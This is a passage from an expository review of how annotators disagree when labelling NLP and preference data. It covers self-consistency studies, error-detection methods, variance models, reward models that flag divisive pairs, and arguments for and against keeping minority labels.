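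People also change their minds. When the researchers trained separate models on each of a person's sessions, the models' predictions differed significantly, which suggests that some participants changed how they decided. It takes more than two answers to the same question to tell a change of mind from a slip. For example, A, A, B, A, A looks like a slip, while A, A, B, B, B looks like a new opinion.

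Other studies of self-consistency are smaller or less direct. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was low for similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. (Alpha is a chance-corrected measure like kappa, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels.) Yet when annotators rated some of the pairs again after a long delay, no rating changed by more than one point. This suggests that the differences between annotators were lasting, although one point is a quarter of the scale's range.

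Inconsistency can also follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Both sets of labels listed much the same functions in the same order, but one set started a step later. Random slips would not produce that shift, though one reader is limited evidence about readers in general.

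Timing may also affect how much annotators agree. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of one another. For tweets they labelled more than a day apart, kappa was 33 points lower. The delay may not be the cause, because the long gaps were mostly in later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure. Those who labelled a tweet in the same minute may also have been working together.

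Asking annotators to label the same items again takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) repeats Krippendorff's warning that annotators can become careless or tired. Annotators who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are. Most seriously, asking again can miss a misunderstanding, because someone who thinks "toxic" means "contains a swear word" will give the same wrong labels every time.

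### More annotators for each item

In natural language inference (NLI), annotators read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers long assumed that every pair had one correct label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this by collecting 50 labels for each of about 500 pairs. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) summarises their finding that disagreement persisted as they added annotators and that noise around one true label could not account for it.

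Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels per item for ChaosNLI. In one item that Choi prints, the premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. Of the 100 annotators, 25 thought that the hypothesis follows, 26 thought that it contradicts the premise, and 49 chose neither. Perhaps the first group took "can be" as a hint that some offices are not helpful. That reading is reasonable, and so is a stricter one on which nothing follows about unhelpful offices. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" here because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

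*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) discusses another ChaosNLI item, whose premise is that technological advances generally come in waves and whose hypothesis is that advances in electronics come in waves. 82 annotators chose entailment, 17 chose neutral and one chose contradiction. The annotator who chose contradiction may well have made a mistake, but it is much harder to believe that 17 people did. Those who chose neutral may have doubted that a general rule about technology has to hold for electronics.

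A large panel gives a precise measurement of the split. With 100 labels, an observed 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, while three labels give almost no information about the population. But 100 people would split about 60 to 40 in both of the cases above, so a precise measurement alone can't distinguish them.

Comparing items helps a little more. On the easy pairs in the kidney study, fewer than 1% of choices went to the unpopular patient. Carelessness could explain the second contested pair only if the same people's error rate rose from 1% to about 47% within the same sessions. Someone who believes in a single correct label can reply that hard items cause more errors, as in the GLAD model, and adding annotators can't resolve that disagreement.

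ChaosNLI also exaggerates how common such splits are, because it consists of items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. It is also hard to predict which sentences will divide people. Choi found that negation, words such as "most" and "only", and similar features explain only a few per cent of the variation in disagreement in ChaosNLI.

### Reasons that annotators review later

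By definition, an annotation error is a label that its own annotator would reject on careful review. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, turned that definition into a procedure:

1. Four annotators labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give an item more than one label, and they produced 1,933 reasons.
2. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the reasons for every item, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Their own reasons were among them.
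3. A label on an item counted as an error if everyone who had given a reason for it later rejected their own reason.

In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", because the premise gives no upper limit. One chose "follows", but on review all four annotators rejected the reason for that label, including the one who wrote it. The fourth chose "contradicts", because the text mentions 5 or 6 cents and not $5. Two other annotators accepted this reason, but the one who wrote it no longer did, so the label counts as an error.

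Annotators accepted 89% of their own reasons on review. Before the review, the items had an average of 1.76 different labels each (878 in total). Afterwards they had 1.50 (749 in total). So about 15% of the labels were errors by this definition, and many items still had more than one valid label. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted would have raised it to 0.69, but would also have removed labels that the annotators who gave them still defended.

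The review is an imperfect test of error. Annotators saw their colleagues' reasons at the same time as their own, so a good argument could have persuaded them to abandon a label that was defensible when they gave it. The question was also easy to answer yes to, because people can see that a reason makes sense without sharing the view behind it, so accepting a reason is weaker evidence than choosing the same label again from scratch.

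Because VariErr records which labels are errors, Weber-Genzel and colleagues could test how well various signals find them. For each signal, they ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious and counted the errors among the top 100.

| Signal | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Average probability during training | 24 |
| Few of 100 ChaosNLI annotators chose the label | 35 |
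| Few of the four annotators chose the label | 42 |
| GPT-4's score for the reasons | 46 |
| Few colleagues accepted the reasons | 47 |

Rare labels were errors much more often than labels picked at random, so filtering by agreement does help find errors. But someone still defended 58 of the 100 labels with the least support among the four annotators. The training-based method did worse, and many of the labels in its top 100 came from items with only one valid label, where there was no disagreement to mistake for error.

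Annotators' reasons for their labels can also show where disagreement comes from. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted these reasons into types for VariErr and a similar dataset, LiveNLI. Annotators who reasoned the same way mostly gave the same label. If accidental mislabelling had caused most of the disagreement, annotators with the same reasoning would often have given different labels.

Agreement can hide differences, though. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), which introduced LiveNLI, found that annotators gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of the data. It also found varied labels on items where all the original annotators had agreed. A unanimous vote among a few people is therefore weak evidence that everyone understood the item the same way.

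### Patterns across groups

Random errors should be unrelated to who the annotators are. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's answer and 60 call it safe. Those 60 include 40 of the 50 people under age 40, but only 20 of the 50 older people. Random errors equally common in both groups would almost never produce a gap of 40 percentage points, so something about the groups must affect their ratings.

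DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, lets researchers study how ratings vary with demographic categories. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) deliberately hired a wide range of annotators for this purpose, according to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank. Most preference datasets do not allow this comparison because their developers publish little about who the annotators were.

A gap between groups still needs an explanation. The older annotators might have different values, or they might have misunderstood some slang, which would make their labels consistent but wrong. One group might also have worked less carefully. A researcher who compares enough groups will also find gaps by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

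The lack of a gap between demographic groups proves even less. In world 2, the people who prefer B could be spread evenly over every age, sex and country. Their answers would then look like random error in a demographic analysis, even though each person would give the same answer again. A researcher has to follow individuals across items to detect them.

### A model with four sources of variation

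Chew and colleagues combine these ideas in the model of label error mentioned earlier, which can give each annotator her own true label. If annotator $i$ labels item $j$ on occasion $t$, the label depends on five quantities:

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the annotators' shared reading of the item. The table explains the other four terms with the team's examples, in which two annotators label remarks as offensive or not.

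| Quantity | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta_{ij}$ | Interpretation | One annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and the other never does |
| $\beta_j$ | Item | "Oh, that's just perfect" is unclear without context, and neither annotator can settle on an answer |
| $\rho_i$ | Annotator | Both think sarcasm is offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it |
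| $\sigma_{ijt}$ | Occasion | One annotator gets an insult wrong in the first session and right in the second |

The Dawid-Skene model has no $\delta$. In the new model, world 1 is all $\sigma$ and world 2 is all $\delta$. Both terms are specific to one annotator and one item, so a single label from each annotator on each item cannot separate them, but repeat labels can. Separating $\delta$ from $\rho$ is harder, because an annotator who misses sarcasm and one who does not mind it will both keep choosing "not offensive". Only the first would change her label if a colleague pointed out the sarcasm.

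To find out which source dominates in a dataset, Chew and colleagues propose a diagnostic for data like VariErr's, where annotators judge one another's labels. It models the probability that judge $k$ accepts the label that author $i$ gave to item $j$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha + \text{author}_i + \text{judge}_k + \text{item}_j + \text{pair}_{ik}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the average acceptance rate. The other terms vary around zero, and the method estimates the variance of each. If the item variance is much larger than the rest, annotators mostly find the same items difficult, and it is reasonable to assume one true label per item. If the author and pair variances are much larger than the item variance, the disagreement depends on who is labelling and who is judging. A high pair variance means some annotators accept each other's reasoning more often than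 expected from their general strictness.

The team applied this to 7,710 judgements from VariErr, which has 500 items and four annotators. An average judge accepted an average label about 90% of the time. The last column below converts each variance into the acceptance rates for cases one standard deviation below and above average.

| Source | Variance | Share of the four | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
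| Judge | 1.16 | 49% | 76% to 97% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% | 78% to 96% |
| Pair | 0.23 | 10% | 86% to 94% |
| Author | 0.02 | 1% | 89% to 92% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single shared one, because the differences between judges persist and some pairs of annotators consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning.

The evidence for this is less clear than the conclusion suggests. By the stated rule, the author and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance, but both are much smaller. The variance between judges is the largest, but a strict judge may read the sentences the same way as the others and just be reluctant to click "yes". The pair effect is the best sign of shared interpretations, but it is modest. In four of the 16 pairs, annotators judged their own reasons, so a tendency to approve one's own work could explain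 part of the pair effect.

The team also modelled errors under two definitions. In the first, a label is an error if it differs from the consensus, meaning the label with the most accepted reasons. These errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). In the second, a label is an error if its annotator later rejected the reason for it. These errors varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). An annotator whose error rate was one standard deviation below average rejected about 2% of her own reasons, and one whose rate was one above rejected about 21%. Some annotators may have been less careful in the first round, or harder on themselves in the second.

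Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error when errors were defined by consensus, but only 0.68 times the odds when annotators reviewed their own labels. So people usually stood by their labels on the items where others disagreed with them. The ninefold figure is partly a result of how the team defined ambiguity. They called an item ambiguous when annotators had accepted more than one label for it, and such items have more labels that differ from the consensus. Text features such as sentence length and shared words were poor predictors of error under either definition.

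Chew and colleagues say they found evidence for all four sources, but the evidence for occasion as a source is weak. The two "trials" per label in their consensus model are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which also takes the reason into account. Normally, two trials would mean that annotators labelled the item twice. The variation between these trials shows that the scoring rule matters, but it can't show whether tiredness or distraction affected the labels.

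Chew and colleagues describe the diagnostic as evidence towards human label variation, but say that a high pair variance does not by itself establish pluralism. Two annotators may agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as assuming that a hypothesis follows whenever it repeats words from the premise, or because they learned from the same training examples. The groups may also reflect expertise, with specialists on one side and novices on the other, in which case one side could be wrong. The team also wants tests with repeated labels, other tasks and more annotators, since four people are too few to estimate how much annotators vary in general.

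If the diagnostic shows that most of the variation comes from the items, they advise spending money on clearer items and instructions. If most of it comes from the annotators, they advise keeping each annotator's labels separate and collecting repeat judgements.

### What divides annotators of preference pairs

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in preference data, where the usual evidence is the prompt and the two answers. They count a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The two figures are not quite comparable because MultiPref's annotators compared the answers directly, while HelpSteer2's scored each answer separately and the researchers inferred preferences by subtracting one score from the other.

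By themselves, these shares are compatible with world 1. If four annotators all prefer the same answer and each records the wrong one 12% of the time, at least one of them will dissent on about 40% of pairs. This calculation ignores ties and slight preferences. The 68% self-consistency above implies an error rate higher than 12%. The case for real differences therefore depends on what the divided pairs look like.

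The researchers examined 100 pairs from each dataset on which annotators were divided, and developed a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes, allowing several per pair. Their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
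| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Length, format and unclear prompts make up 60% of the causes of disagreement recorded for HelpSteer2 and about half of those for MultiPref. A disagreement over length is real, since an annotator who likes short answers has not made a mistake, but it is a difference in taste that an instruction from the user can often settle. When a prompt is unclear, annotators may want the same thing and disagree only about what the user meant. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One answer described such a server, while the other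 began to act like one.

Differences of value are most likely in the categories about refusals, especially refusals for safety. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should list ways to discipline a pet may disagree about harm or about how far a company should restrict its users. When both answers are refusals, the dispute can be about whether a refusal should criticise the user. Even here, some annotators will share values and differ only in how much they dislike being lectured, so these categories can help locate differences of value but can't be used to count them. Refusals for lack of ability are less relevant. In one example, an answer stated that an arithmetic question in odd spelling was impossible to evaluate.

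Safety disputes appear in MultiPref but not in the HelpSteer2 sample. One likely reason is that MultiPref includes prompts from the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH. How often value conflicts appear depends heavily on whether the prompts raise them, so finding few in one dataset does not mean that its annotators have similar values. The samples are also small. If the percentages come from the 50 pairs that all three researchers labelled, 16% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

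Some disagreements fit none of the ten causes well. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank reproduce a pair of answers from MultiPref to a user who asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer is no, and the other is that the question remains open. Annotators who disagree about these answers may have different beliefs about minds, or different standards for when a model should give a definite answer.

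### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's predictions reflect disagreement between annotators. They trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama 3 8B on each dataset, once with the majority label for each pair and once with every annotator's label as a separate example. On held-out pairs, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the answer it scored higher.

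| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Annotators agree on a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators are divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

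On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about pairs that annotators disagreed on than about pairs they agreed on, and it was most confident where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on all the labels, including the dissenting ones, made the model less confident about everything, but it scored the disputed pairs about as decisively as the agreed ones.

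Part of the problem is that a single reward for each answer cannot show whether people are indifferent or have strong but opposing preferences.

Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model predict a bell curve for each answer's reward, with an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two rewards also follows a bell curve. The method counts differences within 0.5 of zero as ties, differences from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences match the annotators' labels.

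Suppose the average difference is zero for two pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for one and 2 for the other.

| Standard deviation | Tie | Slight preference, each way | Significant preference, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 23% |

A Bradley-Terry model would give 0.5 both for a pair that nearly everyone considers equal and for a pair that splits people evenly into opposing camps.

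To pick out divided pairs, the method computes

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

and flags those with the lowest values, where the constant $\lambda$ comes from tuning on separate data. A second version, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts how many annotators will give an answer each of the five possible scores. It treats an answer as divisive if both the lowest and the highest score are likely.

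The table compares these models by preference accuracy and by AUROC for telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Bell curves | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |
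| Distribution over scores | – | 65.9% | – | 0.648 |

For the Bradley-Terry models, treating a small difference in reward as the sign of a divided pair worked slightly worse than guessing. The bell-curve model did better without losing any accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.615 means that it ranks a divided pair as more divisive than an agreed one only about 62% of the time. That may be useful for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is too unreliable for deciding which dissenting labels to delete. The model also learns only that labels vary, not why, so it could rate a pair as divisive because annotators often mislabel it by mistake.

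Language models used as judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner for 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request from the harmlessness prompts and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also used their score-distribution model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts that uses a language model as judge. They read the 50 prompts ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some models had complied while others had refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. Cleaning preference data with such a judge would flag annotators who preferred a refusal in these cases, even if they did so consistently.

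## Arguments over which disagreement to keep

Suppose the project in the pet example asks Dana about her label and she stands by it. She understood the question and thinks a light smack is acceptable. Her label is not an annotation error, but the project still has to decide whether a chatbot should learn from it. People who want to keep such labels often appeal to "pluralism", a word that covers three different claims.

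### Three claims called pluralism

The simplest claim is that people disagree, and the repeated labels and large panels described above support it for many kinds of item.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which do not all reduce to one. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known modern defender, argued that liberty and equality can conflict and that there is no common measure for deciding how much of one to give up for the other. Monists hold that there is only one basic value, such as happiness, and that everything else matters because it contributes to that value. *Value Pluralism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits monism with simplicity and notes that pluralists have difficulty explaining how different values compare. According to the philosopher Blum, monism was the dominant view for most of the history of philosophy but has few defenders today.

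John Rawls made the political claim that people who reasonably disagree deserve a say. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* summarises his view that people who reason freely arrive at different religious and moral doctrines, and that only oppressive state power could unite them on one. He attributed this disagreement to the "burdens of judgment". For example, evidence is often mixed, and people's experiences lead them to weigh it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* stresses that such disagreement does not simply come from irrationality, prejudice or self-interest.

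Disagreement does not prove value pluralism, because two monists who care only about happiness could label the pet item differently if they disagree about whether smacking makes dogs happier in the long run. Disagreement does not prove the political claim either. If a tenth of annotators prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a drug, the developer has no reason to teach the model that dose. Rawls was writing about the state, which people cannot easily leave. Extending his argument to chatbots requires another premise, perhaps that a few companies' models now influence a great many people's opinions.

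A single annotator's values can also conflict. Suppose a user shows a chatbot her first novel, and one answer is frank about its faults while the other is encouraging. An annotator who values both honesty and kindness might choose the frank answer and still regret its coldness. The encyclopedia's entry on value pluralism reports an argument by Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams that such regret can be rational even after the right choice. The regret is hard to explain if the two answers differ only in how much they offer of the same value.

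The annotator might choose the encouraging answer a week later, and a test of self-consistency would count this as a slip or a change of mind. A better test is to improve one answer slightly. If she finds the two answers exactly equal, the improvement should settle her choice, but if she is torn between honesty and kindness, she may remain undecided. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Most preference scales don't distinguish these cases. When torn, she would probably choose "slightly better", the same rating she would give to two nearly identical answers.

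### Disagreement as information

Gruber and colleagues describe several researchers who treat disagreement as information. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that it can reveal problems with the items, the label categories or the annotators. If people split on one sentence and agree on the rest, that sentence may be vague. If they keep confusing the same two labels, the definitions may overlap. Gruber and colleagues also include Barbara Plank, who introduced the term "human label variation". Perspectivists, such as Federico Cabitza and colleagues, regard the labels on an item as a sample of the opinions in a population. On that view, keeping only the majority label discards information about how opinions are divided.

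The best practical argument for keeping each annotator's labels is that users can compute a majority vote from them later but cannot recover them from the vote. Percentages also lose information. If ten annotators split eight to two on each of 100 comments, the percentages do not show whether the same two people dissented every time. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) therefore ask developers to release each annotator's labels and let users decide whether to aggregate them. They also ask for information about annotators' backgrounds where developers can share it responsibly.

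Sharing annotators' backgrounds can threaten their privacy. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used a dataset that recorded annotators' demographics and their answers to a short survey. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so most combinations pointed to one person even without a name.

### Disagreement as an end in itself

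In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu and colleagues go further than the argument that dissenting labels carry useful information. (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself.) They would keep these labels even if training on them didn't improve a model's results on any test, because they see the labels as an expression of the diversity of human values. They argue that preserving this diversity matters more now that people ask language models for advice and the models can influence users' decisions and political beliefs.

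They accept that some situations require a single decision and suggest copying the courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. A dataset could likewise have a majority label for training and a record of who disagreed and why. A later developer could use the record to revisit the decision, although this would not change what the first model learned.

The weak point in Xu and colleagues' argument is the inference that disagreement reflects values. Many of the divided preference pairs that Zhang and colleagues studied were about length or formatting, and a developer has little obvious reason to preserve a dispute over bullet points for its own sake. Xu and colleagues also write that annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but this figure seems to come from Zhang and colleagues' "errors" category, which concerns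 the answers rather than the labels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that telling errors from real variation remains difficult in practice and that preserving variation costs money. Their case seems strongest for disputes about harm, where ignoring a group's view can affect how a model treats that group.

### Recording opinions or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that the purpose of a dataset should determine which disagreement to keep. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs a descriptive dataset, which records what annotators themselves believe. An engineer building a filter for a company's content policy needs a prescriptive dataset, in which annotators apply one belief that the guidelines spell out, whether or not they share it.

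The team tested whether guidelines can override personal views. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
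| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help, as annotators who had it disagreed on much the same posts as those who gave their personal opinions. This suggests they fell back on their own views. The detailed guidelines made annotators far more consistent, but this does not show that the guidelines were good or that annotators agreed with them.

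A cleaner should treat labels differently in prescriptive and descriptive projects. If a prescriptive project's guidelines require annotators to prefer a refusal whenever a user asks about hitting animals, the project can correct Dana's label even if she is sincere, and without deciding whether she is right about dogs. The cleaner should compare her label with the guidelines rather than with the other labels, because most annotators may have misread the rule. In a descriptive project, deleting her label would defeat the purpose of the dataset.

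Röttger and colleagues say that most datasets do neither job and fall somewhere in between, with no clear use. HelpSteer2-Preference looks like an example, since it invited personal preferences on close calls and then dropped items where those preferences differed.

Whoever writes the guidelines still has to decide whose belief should count. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can exclude minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing them. But anyone can read published guidelines and object to them, which is much harder to do when an opinion enters a dataset through an outlier filter's threshold.

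### The case for one standard

A single standard is easiest to justify for questions of fact. Fleisig and colleagues, who defend minority opinions on offensive language, accept that averaging works when the truth is clear. They write that if nearly everyone agrees on such an item, the few who differ were probably not paying attention.

Safety rules also need to apply every time. Suppose 70% of annotators want a chatbot to refuse requests for instructions on making a poison. A model that reproduced this split would give the instructions to three in ten of the users who ask, which even some annotators who opposed refusal might not want. Content moderation also needs to be consistent, since two people who post the same comment can fairly expect the same treatment. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) therefore recommends prescriptive guidelines for datasets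 that will train moderation systems.

However, majority voting is a poor way to get this consistency. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that majority labels on subjective items may contradict one another. This can happen because different annotators see different items. If 40% of people find a certain comment hateful, the majority of a random panel of three will call it hateful 35% of the time. Two such panels will therefore give identical copies of the comment opposite labels 46% of the time.

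Even a fixed panel can contradict itself. Suppose a policy defines hate speech as a comment that both targets a protected group and demeans it, and three annotators answer as follows.

| | Targets a group? | Demeaning? | Hate speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority labels can violate a definition even when every annotator applies it correctly, a problem political theorists call the discursive dilemma. A company that needs one standard has good reason to write it down in detail, but this does not justify deleting minority labels.

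A written definition may still leave room for dispute. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not. The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism and compared its answers with the majority labels. The comments it wrongly flagged as sexist included 35 that gave religious or modesty prescriptions, such as that Muslim women must wear the hijab. All three annotators had labelled 23 of these as not sexist.

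Bazaid and Zubiaga cannot tell whether the model is biased against religious content or reads gender norms differently from the annotators. The model's prompt included the definition but not the borderline cases in the annotators' guidelines, so the result resembles Röttger and colleagues' finding that people also needed more than a short definition to apply a rule in the same way.

### Whose labels a majority vote discards

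Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators by computing kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same items. Their three datasets covered hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For joy, the majority labels represented most annotators about equally well. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators on disgust and for more than 450 of the 1,481 on sentiment.

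A low kappa can also come from careless work or chance. Each annotator in the sentiment dataset labelled about 40 texts, so chance alone could easily move an individual's kappa by 0.15. The team therefore checked whether agreement with the majority differed between groups. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a significant difference (p = 0.03). The differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

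The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.27. If kappa follows a bell curve in both groups, there is about a 45% chance that a random Black annotator agrees with the majority more than a random white annotator does. The p-value also calls for some caution, because the significance test is reported with about 2,390 data points, more than the number of annotators in the dataset. The study supports the claim that majority voting discards Black annotators' views more often, but the effect is slight, and race, gender and politics are weak predictors of which individuals get outvoted.

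The Arabic dataset gives better evidence that the discarded labels are sincere. Annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 clear-cut comments among the rest, and the nine annotators each labelled between 95.3% and 100% of theirs correctly. When 96 comments reappeared in later batches, annotators repeated their label 93.4% of the time on average.

By the formula in the previous section, that self-consistency corresponds to an error rate of about 3.4%. If the three annotators always shared the same opinion and differed only through such errors, they would split on about 10% of comments. The observed share is more than three times as high, so most of the splits were probably real differences of opinion. (The estimate would be too low if annotators remembered their first answers.)

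Some of the outvoted labels also look right. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 245 comments that at least some of their models had misclassified. Nineteen of them made a derogatory generalisation about women but had the majority label "not sexist". For 14 of these, one of the three annotators had chosen "sexist". For the other five, all three had chosen "not sexist", so keeping separate labels would not have revealed a problem. A single coder sorted the comments, and the sample included only comments with model errors, so these figures do not show how often majority votes are wrong.

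### Dissent from ignorance, prejudice or bad faith

Keeping all sincere labels also means keeping prejudiced ones. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the United States rated 15 social media posts. Five were racist towards Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including a scale of racist beliefs that covers resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

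People who scored higher on that scale rated the racist posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51) and less racist (correlation −0.57). Differences in racist beliefs can thus statistically account for about a quarter to a third of the variation in these ratings. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found associations in the same direction. Critics have long objected that such scales partly measure political conservatism, which was also associated with lower ratings here.

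For the posts with swearing, the strongest link was with traditional values, at 0.25. A developer could reasonably count a traditionalist's dislike of swearing as a legitimate opinion while discounting a racist's tolerance of racism. That is a moral judgement, and a detector that measures only distance from other labels cannot make it. Most people in a community may also share a prejudice, in which case an agreement filter would delete the labels of those who do not.

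Sap and colleagues also examined PerspectiveAPI, a widely used program for scoring toxicity. On racist posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the team describes the analysis as a pilot, so it is at most weak evidence that a system trained on aggregated labels can reproduce prejudice.

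Ignorance is easier to deal with, because more information can change an annotator's mind. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call text offensive after learning that it was in African American English. They also cite a study of gang-related tweets in which experts who knew the community's language made better-informed judgements than annotators who didn't. A rare label may therefore come from the only annotator who understood the text.

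Bad faith is harder to detect. Suppose 30 members of an online forum join a project to label every criticism of their favourite politician as hateful. Each would label consistently and agree with the others, so a density-based method could treat them as a legitimate cluster. A dataset that preserved every opinion would give them influence in proportion to their numbers. Majority voting would stop them only on items where they were a minority of the annotators. Choosing annotators from a defined population, instead of accepting any volunteer, would make such a campaign harder to organise.

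### Annotators who may not represent anyone

The number of annotators who choose a label is weak evidence of a population's views if the project recruited them haphazardly. Sap and colleagues tried to find a diverse group for their larger study, but 85% of the participants were white, 13% were Black, and liberals outnumbered conservatives two to one. In the Arabic study, all nine annotators were between 20 and 31. Each panel had two men and one woman, so the woman's label could not affect the majority vote when the men agreed. Bazaid and Zubiaga say that three people cannot represent the range of views in a community. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each item.

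This objection applies equally to majority labels, which come from the same people. A developer who has each person's labels and background information can at least correct for some of the imbalance. Xu and colleagues recommend methods from survey research, such as recruiting a set number of people from each group and weighting the answers afterwards.

Suppose 20 of a project's 100 annotators are over 50, but 40% of the chatbot's users are. If 15 of the 20 older annotators and 20 of the 80 younger ones call an answer unsafe, the unweighted share calling it unsafe is 35%. Weighting the age groups by their share of users gives 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 25% = 45%. Weighting cannot help if the project recruited nobody from a group, and it works badly if one or two annotators have to represent thousands of users.

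### When the majority is wrong

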